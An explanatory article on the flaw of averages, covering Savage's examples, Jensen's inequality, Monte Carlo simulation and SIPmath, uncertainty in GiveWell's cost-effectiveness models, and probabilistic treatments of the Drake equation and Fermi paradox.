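# The flaw of averages: why plugging in average inputs gives wrong answers

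## What is the flaw of averages, and when do average inputs give a wrong answer?

The flaw of averages refers to the errors people make when they replace an uncertain quantity with its average and calculate as if they knew the value. A planner who does not know next year's demand, the length of a building job or the return on a pension fund may use the average because the spreadsheet needs a figure. This gives the right answer in some calculations, but in many others the answer is too high or too low.

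The name comes from Sam Savage of Stanford University. In *The Flaw of Averages*, an article for the San Jose Mercury News, Savage (2000) warned that plans which assume average conditions are usually wrong. Savage (2002) repeated the warning under the same title in Harvard Business Review. In his 2009 book, also called *The Flaw of Averages*, he put it more sharply as "Plans based on average assumptions are wrong on average." Richard de Neufville, who teaches the idea at MIT, explains the name as a pun on the law of averages, the belief that pluses and minuses balance out in the end.

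A point estimate is a single number that stands in for an uncertain quantity. A distribution is the set of values the quantity might take, with their probabilities. The mean, also called the average or expected value, is the sum of each possible value multiplied by its probability. The median is the value that the quantity is equally likely to fall above or below. If a repair is equally likely to take one, two or nine weeks, the mean is four weeks and the median is two.

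Savage distinguishes a weak form of the flaw from a strong form. In the weak form, a single number leaves out the range of outcomes around it. In the strong form, even the average is wrong, because average inputs do not give the average output.

Savage's list of averaging errors, *The Seven Thirteen Deadly Sins of Averaging*, includes an example of the weak form alone. Ten eggs are either all in one basket or spread across ten baskets, one in each, and any basket has a 10 percent chance of falling. Nine eggs survive on average either way, but the chance of losing every egg is one in ten with one basket and one in ten billion with ten. The mean is correct but doesn't show this difference in risk. Savage's real example is Orange County, California, which became insolvent in 1994 after officials judged its investments by the interest rates they expected. According to Savage, if they had looked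 at the well-documented range of rates, they would have seen a 5 percent chance of losing $1 billion or more.

The newspaper article's main example is a retirement fund of $200,000 invested in the S&P 500 share index, returning an average of 14 percent a year. Savage calculates that a steady 14 percent would support withdrawals of $32,000 a year for 20 years, though the standard annuity formula gives a figure nearer $30,000. He then applies the same withdrawals to actual returns. A fund that starts in 1974 lasts the 20 years, while one that starts in 1975 runs out after 13, even though the average return is 15.4 percent in both cases. The results differ because bad years do far more damage at the start than at the end, and the average return does not reflect their order.

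### Savage's chips, deadlines and floods

The book's best-known example of the strong form is a microchip. A marketing manager expects annual demand for a new chip to be between 50,000 and 150,000 units. The boss wants one number, so the manager gives the average of 100,000, and the boss plans a production line with exactly that capacity. The spreadsheet shows a profit of $10 million. Profit falls if demand is only 80,000, but it stays at $10 million if demand is 120,000, because the line can make only 100,000 chips. Variation in demand can therefore push profit below $10 million but not above it.

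Savage gives the direction of this error but not its size. Calculating the size requires two assumptions that are not in the book: every level of demand in the range is equally likely (a uniform distribution), and each unsold chip reduces profit by $200. Half the time, demand is at least 100,000 and the firm earns $10 million. In the other half, the shortfall averages 25,000 chips, which reduces the average profit to $5 million. The overall average profit is therefore $7.5 million. The boss's $10 million is the median profit, which the firm will earn exactly half the time, but it is not the mean. A company that budgets for many such products on this basis will earn a quarter less than it planned.

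Average inputs can also lead to the wrong decision. In another of the book's cases, a drug distributor sells an average of five cartons of a perishable antibiotic a month. Each unsold carton costs $50 in spoilage, and each carton short costs $150 in air freight. If the distributor stocks five cartons and assumes demand will be five, the calculated cost is zero. But real demand varies, and surpluses and shortages both cost money, so the average cost is above zero. Five is probably the wrong number to stock, too. One more carton saves $150 if a customer wants it and wastes $50 if nobody does, so it is worth stocking whenever the chance of selling it is above one in four. The distributor should keep adding cartons until the chance falls to one in four, and it can't find that point from average demand alone.

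Average inputs also give wrong deadlines when teams work in parallel, because the project finishes only when the slowest team does. Suppose ten programming teams each write a piece of software that will take between three and nine months, six on average, and their boss promises the whole project in six months. If each team has an even chance of finishing within six months, and the teams' delays are independent (one team's lateness doesn't make another's more or less likely), the chance that all ten finish on time is (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If each duration is also uniformly distributed between three and nine months, the longest of the ten will fall, on average, ten-elevenths of the way from three to nine, so the expected completion time is about 8.5 months instead of six.

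Government auditors call this effect merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Government Accountability Office, gives an example in which two testing paths each have a 60 percent chance of finishing on time, so the milestone that needs both has a 36 percent chance. With a third path, the chance falls to 22 percent. All of these numbers are correct only if the finish times are independent. If one shared cause, such as a late specification, made all ten software teams early or late by the same amount, the chance of finishing within six months would rise back to one in two, and the expected finish would be six months.

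Savage imagines that the Red River at Grand Forks, North Dakota, will crest at either 45 or 55 feet with equal probability, and that the dikes can hold back 50 feet. The average crest of 50 feet would do no damage. But a 55-foot crest would do $2 billion of damage and a 45-foot crest would do none, so the average damage is $1 billion.

Savage labels that version hypothetical. Before the real flood of April 1997, the official outlook for East Grand Forks, just across the river, was about 49 feet, and the river reached 54.35. The National Weather Service put the damage in and around the two towns at $3.6 billion. According to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*, forecasters ran their model with a normal spring warm-up and normal precipitation. The 49 feet was therefore the crest under average weather rather than the average of the possible crests, though Savage describes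 it as an average. That looks like the flaw of averages, and the survey team recommended attaching probabilities to forecasts. Yet a later hydraulic analysis attributed about 3.8 feet of error to the way the model converted water flow into river height: 2.0 feet to the channel's very gentle slope, 0.8 to bridges, and the rest to a missed peak in the flow and to unexplained causes. Running the same model on a whole distribution of rainfall would not have removed that error. Statisticians distinguish between parameter uncertainty, doubt about the numbers that go into a model, and structural uncertainty, doubt about whether the model has the right form.

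### Jensen's inequality

A graph of a calculation, with the input along the bottom and the output up the side, shows why the strong form holds. When the input is equally likely to be either of two values, the average output is the height of the midpoint of the straight line joining those two points on the graph. The output at the average input is the height of the graph directly above or below that midpoint. If the graph is convex, meaning it curves like a bowl, the line runs above it, so the average output is larger than the output at the average input. The average output is smaller if the graph is concave, or curved like an arch, because the line then runs below it.

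The general rule is named after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen, who published it in 1906. For a convex function, the mean output is at least the output at the mean input, and for a concave function it is at most that. Denny (2019), in *Performance in a variable world*, applies the two-point picture to biology. An animal kept at a constant 26°C has a metabolic rate of 4.8 watts per kilogram. If its temperature alternates between 21°C and 31°C, the average is still 26°C, but the average metabolic rate is lower because the curve is concave in that region. A swing of 10°C either way lowers it further.

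How big is the gap? Let *f* be the calculation and *m* the mean of the input. The variance is the average squared distance of the input from its mean, and the second derivative *f″* measures how sharply the graph curves. Then, approximately:

mean output − *f*(*m*) ≈ ½ × *f″*(*m*) × variance

This comes from approximating the graph near *m* by a straight line plus a squared term. The straight-line part adds no error on average, because distances above and below the mean cancel. Squared distances are never negative, so they can't cancel, and their average is the variance. The error therefore grows with the curvature and the uncertainty, and is zero if either is zero.

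Denny warns that the approximation can be well off when the input ranges widely. Liao and Berg (2017), in *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality*, give limits that hold for any range. The gap lies between the variance times half the smallest second derivative in the range and the variance times half the largest. In one of their examples, with an exponential function and a skewed input, the true gap is 0.351 but the simple formula gives 0.206. The formula can't be used for the microchip, because the profit graph is two straight pieces that meet in a corner exactly at the mean, where it has no second derivative. Jensen's inequality still applies, since a graph with such a corner counts as an arch.

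Jensen's inequality does not apply to some of Savage's cases. In *Mindle 4*, a chapter of the book, a bank's employees sell an average of 200 accounts a year, and everyone who sells 201 or more earns a $1,000 bonus. Plugging in average sales gives a bonus of zero, but if half the employees sell 201 or more, the average bonus is $500. Because the bonus jumps at 201 sales, its graph is neither a bowl nor an arch, and the inequality cannot predict the direction of the error. That has to be calculated from the distribution of sales.

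### When the average is too pessimistic

In most of these examples, the actual result is worse than the estimate from average inputs, but when the calculation is convex, the result is better on average. Suppose a project will turn out to be worth either plus $10 million or minus $10 million, with equal chance, and its owner can abandon it for free after learning which. Plugging in the average value of zero makes the project look worthless. But the owner collects $10 million half the time and abandons the project the other half, so it is worth $5 million on average.

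Savage's version is a gas reservoir of one million units. Each unit costs $9.50 to pump and sell, and the average price is $10, which suggests a value of $500,000. In The Objective Standard's review of the book, Savage lets the price be either $7.50 or $12.50. At the low price the owner leaves the gas in the ground and earns nothing, and at the high price the owner earns $3 million, so the average is $1.5 million. The extra value depends heavily on the price distribution. If every price between $7.50 and $12.50 were equally likely, the same arithmetic would give about $900,000. The book gives a value of $1 million for the gas well in a later chapter, *Real Options*. All of these figures are above $500,000, but a buyer would need to know which one to use when deciding how much to bid.

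When the output is a curved function of the input, the option with the lower average input can have the higher average output. Teaching material from MIT compares two sites for a wind turbine whose power in watts, below a certain wind speed, is the cube of that speed in meters per second. At one site the wind blows at 10 meters per second half the time and not at all otherwise, while at the other it blows at a constant 6. The first site has a lower average wind speed, 5 meters per second, but produces an average of 500 watts, compared with 216 at the second.

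### When average inputs are safe

Adding up average inputs always gives the correct average total, whatever the shapes of the distributions and whether or not the quantities move together. *The Flaw of Extremes*, another chapter of Savage's book, gives the example of ten vice presidents who each need $1 million on average. The chief executive can add up the requests and get the correct average of $10 million. Multiplying an average input by a fixed number also gives the correct average. But the sum of the averages doesn't show the chance that the total will exceed $12 million, which depends on whether the ten budgets rise and fall together.

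Multiplying average inputs gives the correct average product if the inputs are independent. If they are not, the average product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together. Suppose a restaurant will serve either 1 or 3 tons of crab, at either $10 or $20 a pound, each with equal chance. Counting a ton as 1,000 pounds for simplicity, the average inputs of 2 tons and $15 a pound give a cost of $30,000. If the inputs are independent, the four possible costs are $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $60,000, which also average $30,000. Now suppose heavy demand pushes up the price, so that 3 tons always goes with $20 and 1 ton with $10. The only possible costs are then $10,000 and $60,000, which average $35,000, and the covariance is the $5,000 difference. Savage sees a similar effect in Red Lobster's all-you-can-eat crab promotion of 2003,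 where a popular offer could itself drive up the price of crab.

Dividing by the average of an uncertain quantity can give a wrong answer, even when the inputs are independent. If an item is equally likely to cost $10 or $30, its average cost is $20, and at that price a dollar buys 0.05 items. But a dollar actually buys either 0.1 or 0.033 items, which averages 0.067, a third more. Liao and Berg generated a random sample of 100 numbers between 10 and 100, for which one divided by the average would understate the average of one-over-the-number by almost 30 percent. Someone with a fixed budget needs the average number of items per dollar, 0.067, while someone who must buy a fixed number of items needs the average cost per item, $20.

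Savage's slogan is false if taken literally, because the ten vice presidents' budget is based on average assumptions and is right on average. De Neufville also overstates when he says that the inequality holds in "all practical cases". In *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta*, Savage (2026) limits the claim to nonlinear functions, meaning calculations whose graph is not straight. Even this is a little too strong, because price times quantity is nonlinear, yet average inputs give the right mean as long as the two are independent. The mean comes out wrong only if the graph of the output against some single input has a curve, a corner or a jump, or if inputs that are multiplied together are dependent.

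### A most likely value is not a mean

All this assumes that the number in the spreadsheet is the mean. Often it is a median or the most likely value, which people give more readily when asked for a best guess. De Neufville's lecture includes all of these in the flaw of averages, but entering the wrong kind of number is a separate mistake, and it makes even a simple sum wrong. Costs and durations tend to have a long tail on the high side, because a job can run over by far more than it can come in under. This tail pulls the mean above the median and the most likely value. In an example from the Project Management Institute's *Decision analysis in projects*, the most likely cost of a project is $40 million and the mean is $45 million.

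GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* gives an example of adding up such numbers. A program will buy 32 unmanned aircraft, and analysts estimate a minimum, a most likely and a maximum cost for each of seven components. The most likely costs add up to $2.47 billion. When GAO simulates the whole range of costs, the chance that $2.47 billion will be enough is only about 15 percent, and the median cost is $2.61 billion. The mean can be calculated without simulation if each cost has a triangular distribution, the usual choice according to GAO. Each component's mean is then the average of its three estimates, and these means add up to $2.63 billion. Nearly nine-tenths of the difference between $2.63 billion and $2.47 billion comes from software, whose most likely cost is $35.5 million per aircraft but whose maximum is $52.5 million. Simulation is still needed to find the 15 percent chance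 and the $2.79 billion that a manager would need to be 80 percent sure of having enough.

### Old mathematics under a new name

Reviewers of Savage's book have complained that its mathematics is old and that it promotes his own tools. A reader commenting on a blog review, *The Flaw of Averages by Sam L. Savage*, thought the discussion of solutions read like an advertisement for proprietary software but still called the book a must-read. The Objective Standard's reviewer found little in the software chapters for people who do not build the kind of models they cover.

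Savage (2009) acknowledges that mathematicians have known the strong form "for over a century" as Jensen's inequality, and in the 2026 article he recalls his father, a mathematical statistician, explaining it to him some 60 years earlier. He chose a new name because he thought the old one would scare managers off. His more original claim is that managers make this error constantly and at great expense. The evidence in the book's opening chapter is anecdotal, and in the Red Lobster case Savage only suspects that the planners worked from averages.

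## How can a calculation carry a whole range of values instead of one number?

The usual way to calculate with a distribution is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats a calculation thousands of times, drawing the inputs at random from their distributions each time. For Savage's microchip, each repetition, or trial, would draw a demand between 50,000 and 150,000, then calculate and save the profit. After 10,000 trials, the average of the saved profits will be close to the correct mean of $7.5 million. The share of trials in which an outcome occurs also estimates the chance of that outcome. Profit is below $5 million whenever demand is below 75,000, so about 2,500 of the 10,000 trials will show a profit that low, a chance of one in four.

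Because the draws are random, two simulations of the same problem give slightly different answers. The typical error in the mean is the standard deviation of the output (the square root of its variance) divided by the square root of the number of trials. For the chip, this error is about $320,000 with 100 trials and $32,000 with 10,000. Extra trials reduce only this sampling error. If low demand is more likely than high demand, a million trials drawn from a uniform distribution will give a precise answer that is too high.

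### Saving the trials

Savage's contribution was to treat the trials as data that people can save, share and reuse. He calls a stored list of trial results a stochastic information packet, or SIP. In *The ChanceOmeter* (2026), an article for the operations research society INFORMS, he recalls that financial engineers did something similar in the 1980s, when they stored the results of huge simulations of asset growth and reused them in later portfolio decisions.

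In 2013 Savage and Harry Markowitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, founded the nonprofit ProbabilityManagement.org to promote the idea. Under its *SIP Standard Specification* (2016), a SIP holds N possible values of one quantity, each with probability 1/N, along with a name and, optionally, notes on where the data came from. The rule for calculating with it is:

SIP(*F*(*X*)) = *F*(SIP(*X*))

Applying the calculation *F* to every value in the SIP of *X* gives the SIP of the answer. The specification includes a sample file with ten values for a quantity named "Domestic", averaging 4.2, and ten for "Foreign", averaging 5.0. Adding the two lists pair by pair, in order, gives ten totals that average 9.2. Seven of them are above 9, so the chance of a total above 9 is 70 percent. Doing this addition doesn't require the simulation that produced the numbers, or any simulation software.

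Multiplication works the same way. *Doing for Uncertainty What Arabic Numerals Did for Numbers* (Savage, 2019) uses the example of a soybean yield with a mean of 200 bushels an acre and a lognormal price with a median of $9 a bushel and a 90th percentile of $12. Multiplying the two SIPs value by value gives the distribution of revenue, which has no easy formula. If yield and price are independent, mean revenue is about $1,846 an acre, slightly more than the $1,800 you get by multiplying the mean yield by the median price.

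Giving every trial equal weight makes rare events hard to represent. If an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance, a SIP of 1,000 trials will contain no case of it about nine times in ten. The 2016 specification left weighted trials to future versions.

### Why the trials must stay in order

Yield and price may well not be independent, since a good harvest can push prices down. SIPs can carry such a link, but only if the trials stay in the same order in every list. Here are five trials in which price falls as demand rises, followed by the same prices after somebody has sorted them from low to high without touching demand:

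| Trial | Demand | Price | Revenue | Price after sorting | Revenue after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | $12 | $960 | $8 | $640 |
| 2 | 90 | $11 | $990 | $9 | $810 |
| 3 | 100 | $10 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 4 | 110 | $9 | $990 | $11 | $1,210 |
| 5 | 120 | $8 | $960 | $12 | $1,440 |
| Mean | 100 | $10 | $980 | $10 | $1,020 |

Multiplying the mean demand by the mean price gives $1,000, which is too high for the original trials because their covariance is negative. Sorting doesn't change the distribution of prices, but it raises mean revenue to $1,020 and the chance of earning more than $1,000 from zero to two in five. In the standard, a set of SIPs whose trials line up is called a SLURP, a stochastic library unit with relationships preserved. Anyone who reorders one SIP in the set must reorder all the others in the same way.

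Adding the means of several inputs gives the mean of their total, but adding the limits of their ranges usually doesn't give the range of the total. Many analysts make this mistake when they add up all their pessimistic inputs to get a pessimistic total, and do the same with their optimistic ones. *Incorporating and visualizing uncertainty in cost effectiveness analyses* tests this method on four independent inputs, each with a mean of 0 and a 90 percent chance of lying between −1.6 and 1.6. Adding the limits gives a range of −6.4 to 6.4, but simulation gives −3.3 to 3.3. The wider range would be correct only if the four inputs always rose and fell together. For the product of four lognormal inputs, multiplying the limits makes the range 13 times too wide.

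### From Shell to SIPmath 3.0

The first large use of SIPs that Savage describes was at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in 2005. He reported it the next year with Stefan Scholtes of Cambridge University and Daniel Zweidler, who ran Shell's global exploration planning. Their simulation covered 100 oil exploration projects, with 20 measures of each project's performance in each of 25 years. With 1,000 trials, that made 50 million numbers, which took hours to generate but had to be generated only once. Managers evaluated a portfolio by adding its projects' SIPs, so they could swap projects in and out and immediately see the chance of meeting each of several conflicting goals.

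Adding the projects' results works only if each trial assumes the same conditions for every project. If oil is cheap in trial 317 for one project, it has to be cheap in trial 317 for all of them, or the total will make the portfolio look safer than it is. Savage describes what managers could compare, but gives no evidence on whether the portfolios they chose earned more.

The 2016 standard stores every trial, in an Excel workbook or a text file. Version 3.0 of the standard, called SIPmath, appeared in 2021 and stores a recipe for regenerating the trials instead. The recipe has three parts. A random number generator designed by the consultant Doug Hubbard turns a seed and a trial number into a number between 0 and 1, and does so identically on every computer. A "copula layer" adjusts these numbers so that related quantities move together. Then a formula called the metalog, from the decision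 analyst Tom Keelin, converts each number into a value of the quantity. Its simplest version is:

*M*(*y*) = *a* + *b* × ln(*y* / (1 − *y*))

Here *y* is the number between 0 and 1, *a* is the median and *b* sets the spread. For a task with *a* = 6 weeks and *b* = 1, a *y* of 0.5 gives 6 weeks and a *y* of 0.9 gives 8.2 weeks, which is the 90th percentile. Further terms make the distribution lopsided or change its tails.

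Savage says that a small file can now express hundreds of millions of trials, and that any given trial, such as trial 317, is the same in Excel, Python or a web page. This adds the assumption that the fitted curve captures the features of the original data that matter. The curve smooths out any feature it has no term for, so the regenerated trials will lack that feature too.

By June 2026 Savage was building such tools with AI. His ChanceOmeter is a web page about a smaller version of the ten-team software problem, with four parallel tests that take six weeks each on average. The user looks for a deadline with a 90 percent chance of success. Savage finds that most people put the chance of finishing all four tests within six weeks at about half, but it is closer to 1 in 16. To make the page, he gave ChatGPT a SIPmath 3.0 file of the four durations, an image for the button and a plain-language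 description of the problem, and did no coding himself. Tools this easy to build remove one reason for using averages, but someone still has to supply believable durations.

### Guesstimate and Squiggle

Effective altruists, who try to direct money to where it does the most good, use tools of their own. One is Guesstimate, a spreadsheet whose cells can hold distributions. It can import a SLURP and turn each SIP into a new quantity in the model, according to *SIPS and SLURPS*, a Guesstimate documentation page in use in September 2025. Another is Squiggle, a small programming language from the nonprofit Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. Typing "0.75 to 0.9" in Squiggle creates a distribution in which a value has a 90 percent chance of falling between those numbers.

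Squiggle treats such a range as lognormal by default, which can change the mean a great deal when the range is wide. *Making better estimates with scarce information* uses a range of 0.5 to 50. The mean is 13.3 if the distribution is lognormal, roughly half the 25.25 it would be if the distribution were normal. With a narrow range, the two shapes give nearly the same mean.

In 2022 Sam Nolan, one of its developers, used Squiggle to rebuild GiveWell's model of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. GiveWell evaluates charities and directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the ones it rates best. *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell's GiveDirectly Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Nolan, 2022) put the mean cost of doubling one person's consumption for a year at $469, with a 95 percent interval of $131 to $1,185. At the time, Nolan described Squiggle as "pre-alpha",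 with many known and unknown bugs.

Nolan calculated the uncertainty of an input formally where data allowed. He guessed the rest with the help of an experienced forecaster, and he thinks the guesses account for most of the width of the interval. The distribution still corrects the error of dividing by an average cost. Dividing $1 by $469 gives 0.0021 doublings per dollar, but if the costs are roughly lognormal, Nolan's interval implies a mean of about 0.0030, which is about 40 percent higher.

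Rebuilding the model also showed that GiveWell valued every doubling of consumption equally in one place but elsewhere assumed that each further doubling is worth less than the last. Using the second assumption throughout cut the mean cost by 11 percent, to $416. One commenter objected that the evidence for that assumption came from Britain and might not hold in countries as poor as Uganda. Another, from a different charity evaluator, supported the project but asked what it meant in practice and whether it was worth the extra time.

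GiveWell has since revised its view of GiveDirectly by far more than 11 percent. On a page updated in September 2026, GiveWell (2026) rates the program three to four times as cost-effective as it previously thought, based on new research. Expressed as a lower cost, that would reduce $469 to between $117 and $156, around the edge of Nolan's interval. The comparison is loose because GiveWell's newer model also counts benefits such as fewer child deaths. But this is a large part of the problem with Nolan's interval, which covered uncertainty about the numbers in the old model and could not cover benefits that model left out.

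### Has it changed what GiveWell funds?

GiveWell's models combine the size of a problem, the effect of a program and its cost, and for years GiveWell entered a single number for each. Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism of its work, argued that using single numbers exposed it to the optimizer's curse, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described in 2006.

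Suppose ten programs are all ten times as good as giving cash, and the estimate for each is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 3. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 14.6, so a funder who picks the highest will usually be disappointed. Ten parallel software teams finish late for the same reason, which is that the average of the largest value is higher than the largest of the averages. Picking the highest estimate also favors programs with poor evidence, because their errors are bigger. Haber proposed putting distributions on the inputs, running a Monte Carlo simulation and ranking programs by a low percentile of the result, such as the 20th, instead of by the best guess.

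GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in December 2023, accepts that the curse is real but rejects this remedy. The textbook cure is to pull each noisy estimate toward a prior, meaning what one would have expected before seeing the data. If both are normally distributed, the formula is:

adjusted estimate = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × prior mean

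where *w* is the prior's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. The noisier the estimate, the smaller its weight *w*. GiveWell makes such adjustments informally, one input at a time. A trial of deworming found that treated children earned 10 percent more as adults, and GiveWell counts only 13 percent of that effect, because nobody has replicated the result and it looks too large beside the modest effects on schooling. Ranking programs by the 20th percentile as well, GiveWell argues, would penalize deworming twice for the same doubt.

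The reply is convincing only where GiveWell makes the adjustments, and GiveWell admits that it sometimes hasn't. Tests of whether mosquitoes resist insecticide are so noisy that results within one country can range from 0 to 100 percent. GiveWell had simply averaged them, which cut the estimated benefit of bed nets by 59 percent in Chad but by only 14 percent in neighboring Nigeria. It planned to adjust the input itself, for example by moving each country's figure toward a regional average. It also concedes that it can't prove its method is better than Haber's, because nobody observes the true effects.

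*Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao, 2022) extended the Squiggle work to GiveWell's top charities and found that using distributions moved the means only slightly. Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements, ranked first by mean. The strong form of the flaw was therefore present but too small to matter much.

One of the three, Tanae Rao, later applied the formula above to the final results in *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, and this time the ranking changed. New Incentives, which pays parents to have their infants vaccinated, dropped from second place to fourth. The size of the drop depends on how wide the distributions are. If the standard deviations are cut to a quarter, New Incentives comes third, and if they are cut to an eighth, it stays second. Many of those widths are guesses,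 which makes the new ranking a guess too. Rao calls the method rough and has since added a note withdrawing his endorsement of some of the post's arguments. GiveWell's objection also applies here, because its models already contained skeptical adjustments before Rao made another.

Nolan and colleagues thought distributions were more useful for deciding what to research. In each trial of their simulation they picked whichever charity came out best, as if research had revealed the truth, and averaged the results. They then compared this with always funding the charity with the highest mean:

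(mean of the best − best of the means) / mean of the best = 0.113

Perfect information about these charities would be worth at most 11.3 percent of the budget, assuming the whole budget could move to whichever charity proved best. Real research only reduces uncertainty, and the suggested research spending is about a tenth of that maximum. Point estimates alone could not have produced the 11.3 percent figure, because they contain no uncertainty for research to reduce.

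In its 2023 reply, GiveWell promised to publish the 25th and 75th percentiles of key inputs, and in some cases of the final result. For example, its best guess was that a bed-net campaign in Uganda was 18 times as cost-effective as cash, and a Monte Carlo simulation gave a range of 7 to 27. GiveWell would continue to rank programs by the best guess.

In December 2025, GiveWell published its reasons for a $96 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation for bed nets in four African countries. The page, also titled *Against Malaria Foundation*, gives ranges for most of the uncertain inputs in its Nigerian example and shows how each would change the result if the other inputs stayed fixed. The death rate from malaria matters most. At its 25th percentile the program is 7 times as good as cash, and at its 75th it is 22 times as good. The final estimate, however, is a single figure, 15 times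 as good as cash, with no range. GiveWell's minimum for such grants was then 8, so a plausible error in one input could have put the program just below that minimum, and the page lists the malaria burden first among its reservations.

GiveWell still uses best guesses to decide which programs clear its funding bar, although it calls its figures "extremely rough" and also weighs factors such as a charity's track record. In May 2026 it lowered the bar to 6 times its benchmark, which is worth about the same as the old cash standard. A program rated at 7 generally would not have qualified in 2025 but now does, even if the evidence about it hasn't changed. GiveWell is also paying for more evidence, which is closer to what Nolan and colleagues recommended. GiveWell's *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* (2026) describes a survey that reduced uncertainty about several inputs for one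 program and helped GiveWell decide to renew the program's funding.

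## Did probability distributions dissolve the Fermi paradox?

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that our galaxy holds many civilizations and the lack of any sign of one. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked where everybody was over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. The expectation usually rests on the Drake equation, which the radio astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961. It estimates *N*, the average number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy at any one time, by multiplying seven factors:

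*N* = *R* × *fp* × *ne* × *fl* × *fi* × *fc* × *L*

Astronomers have some data on the first three factors and almost none on the last four. The table defines each factor and gives its range from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, then at Oxford University.

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | Stars that form in the galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
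| *fp* | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| *ne* | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| *fl* | Share of habitable planets where life arises | Almost 0 to 1 |
| *fi* | Share of those where intelligence arises | 0.001 to 1 |
| *fc* | Share of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| *L* | Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

Most people who enter one best guess per factor get a large *N*, which makes the silence puzzling. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the puzzle comes from using single numbers, because that means treating guesses as facts.

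### A toy galaxy

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives the example of an invented galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance that a civilization arises at any one star is the product of nine independent factors. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely.

Someone working with averages would set all nine factors to 0.1. The chance per star is then one in a billion, so the expected number of civilizations is 100. The chance that all 100 billion stars fail to produce one is:

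(1 − 10⁻⁹)^100,000,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴

With distributions, the expected number is still 100, because the factors are independent. But when Sandberg and colleagues simulated the galaxy, it was empty in 21.45 percent of the runs.

Those empty galaxies come mostly from low values of the factors. If all nine factors are 0.05, the expected number of civilizations falls from 100 to 0.2, and the chance of an empty galaxy rises to 82 percent. If all nine are 0.2, the expected number rises to 51,200, but the chance of an empty galaxy can fall by at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is all it was to begin with. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, since the chance of an empty galaxy for a given *N* is e⁻ᴺ, whose graph is convex.

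The median of *N* in the toy galaxy is only about 9. About 2 percent of draws give more than 1,000 civilizations, and they contribute nearly 40 of the average of 100. Average inputs therefore give the correct mean but understate the chance of being alone by a factor of more than 10⁴².

### The real estimates

Sandberg and colleagues then did two calculations with the Drake equation itself. For the first, they collected published estimates of each factor and repeatedly drew one estimate per factor at random. The mean *N* was 53 million, the median was 100, and *N* was below 1 in 30 percent of draws. They suspect that published estimates tend to be too high, because people who doubt that aliens exist seldom publish a number.

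For the second calculation, they chose their own distributions. Six of the factors are log-uniform over the ranges in the table, so a value between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100. For the origin of life, they set *fl* = 1 − e⁻ʳ, where the rate *r* is the expected number of times life starts on a habitable planet. The rate is lognormal with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

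There is an argument for a spread like that. Nobody knows how long the first self-copying molecule had to be, and the odds of assembling a particular chain by chance shrink exponentially with its length. If the chain is built from four kinds of unit, adding 50 units lowers the odds by a factor of about 10³⁰.

With these distributions, the mean *N* is 27 million and the median is 0.32. The chance that *N* is below 1 is 52 percent, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is 38 percent. The galaxy can still hold a civilization when *N* is below 1. An *N* of 0.5, for example, leaves a 39 percent chance of at least one. This matters little here because *N* is far below 1 in most of the draws below 1.

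Lumina, a modeling software company, rebuilt the second calculation and blames the paradox on Savage's flaw of averages. In Lumina's model, entering the median of every factor gives an *N* of 2,000, while entering the means gives 27 million, which is the correct mean. Both results imply practically no chance that we are alone. The means are enough to calculate the expected number of civilizations, so the full distributions aren't needed for that.

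### What the silence adds

None of these percentages take into account that nobody has found an alien civilization. Sandberg and colleagues included this evidence using Bayes' rule. They multiplied the prior probability of each *N* by the probability of finding nothing if that *N* were correct, then rescaled the results to add up to 1.

The size of the update depends on what we count as evidence. If the evidence is only that a sample of stars shows no civilization, the chance that *N* is below 1 rises from 52 to 53 percent. It rises to 57 percent if we assume there is no civilization within a certain distance of Earth, and to 66 percent if we assume nobody has settled our neighborhood. The largest update, to 99.6 percent, comes from assuming that we would notice a civilization using the energy of a whole galaxy, even in another galaxy. Under these assumptions, the chance of being alone in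 the observable universe ranges from 39 to 85 percent.

In this model, the silence is mostly evidence that life rarely starts. It is much weaker evidence that civilizations destroy themselves, which is how some people have read it. A small *N* needs at least one small factor, and the lifetime *L* can vary by only eight orders of magnitude, while the origin of life can be 50 orders of magnitude rarer than the median without being a surprising draw. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the claim that the rare step lies in our past holds only if the uncertainty about the early steps spans at least seven orders of magnitude.

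### How much depends on the origin of life?

As a check, Sandberg and colleagues fixed the other six factors at their most favorable values and left only the origin of life uncertain. The chance that we are alone was still 41 percent for the galaxy and 32 percent for the observable universe. The result therefore holds even with optimistic assumptions about everything else, but it depends mostly on the distribution for the origin of life.

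Lumina considers that distribution too extreme and tried others. The 52 percent in this table is the original result, and the other figures are Lumina's:

| Assumption about the origin of life | Chance that *N* is below 1 |
|---|---|
| It happens on every habitable planet | 10% |
| It happens on 16 percent of them | 17% |
| The share is uncertain, with a mean of 9 percent | 23% |
| Lognormal rate, standard deviation of 22 orders of magnitude | 48% |
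| Lognormal rate, standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude | 52% |
| Rate calculated from time, volume and reaction speed | 84% |

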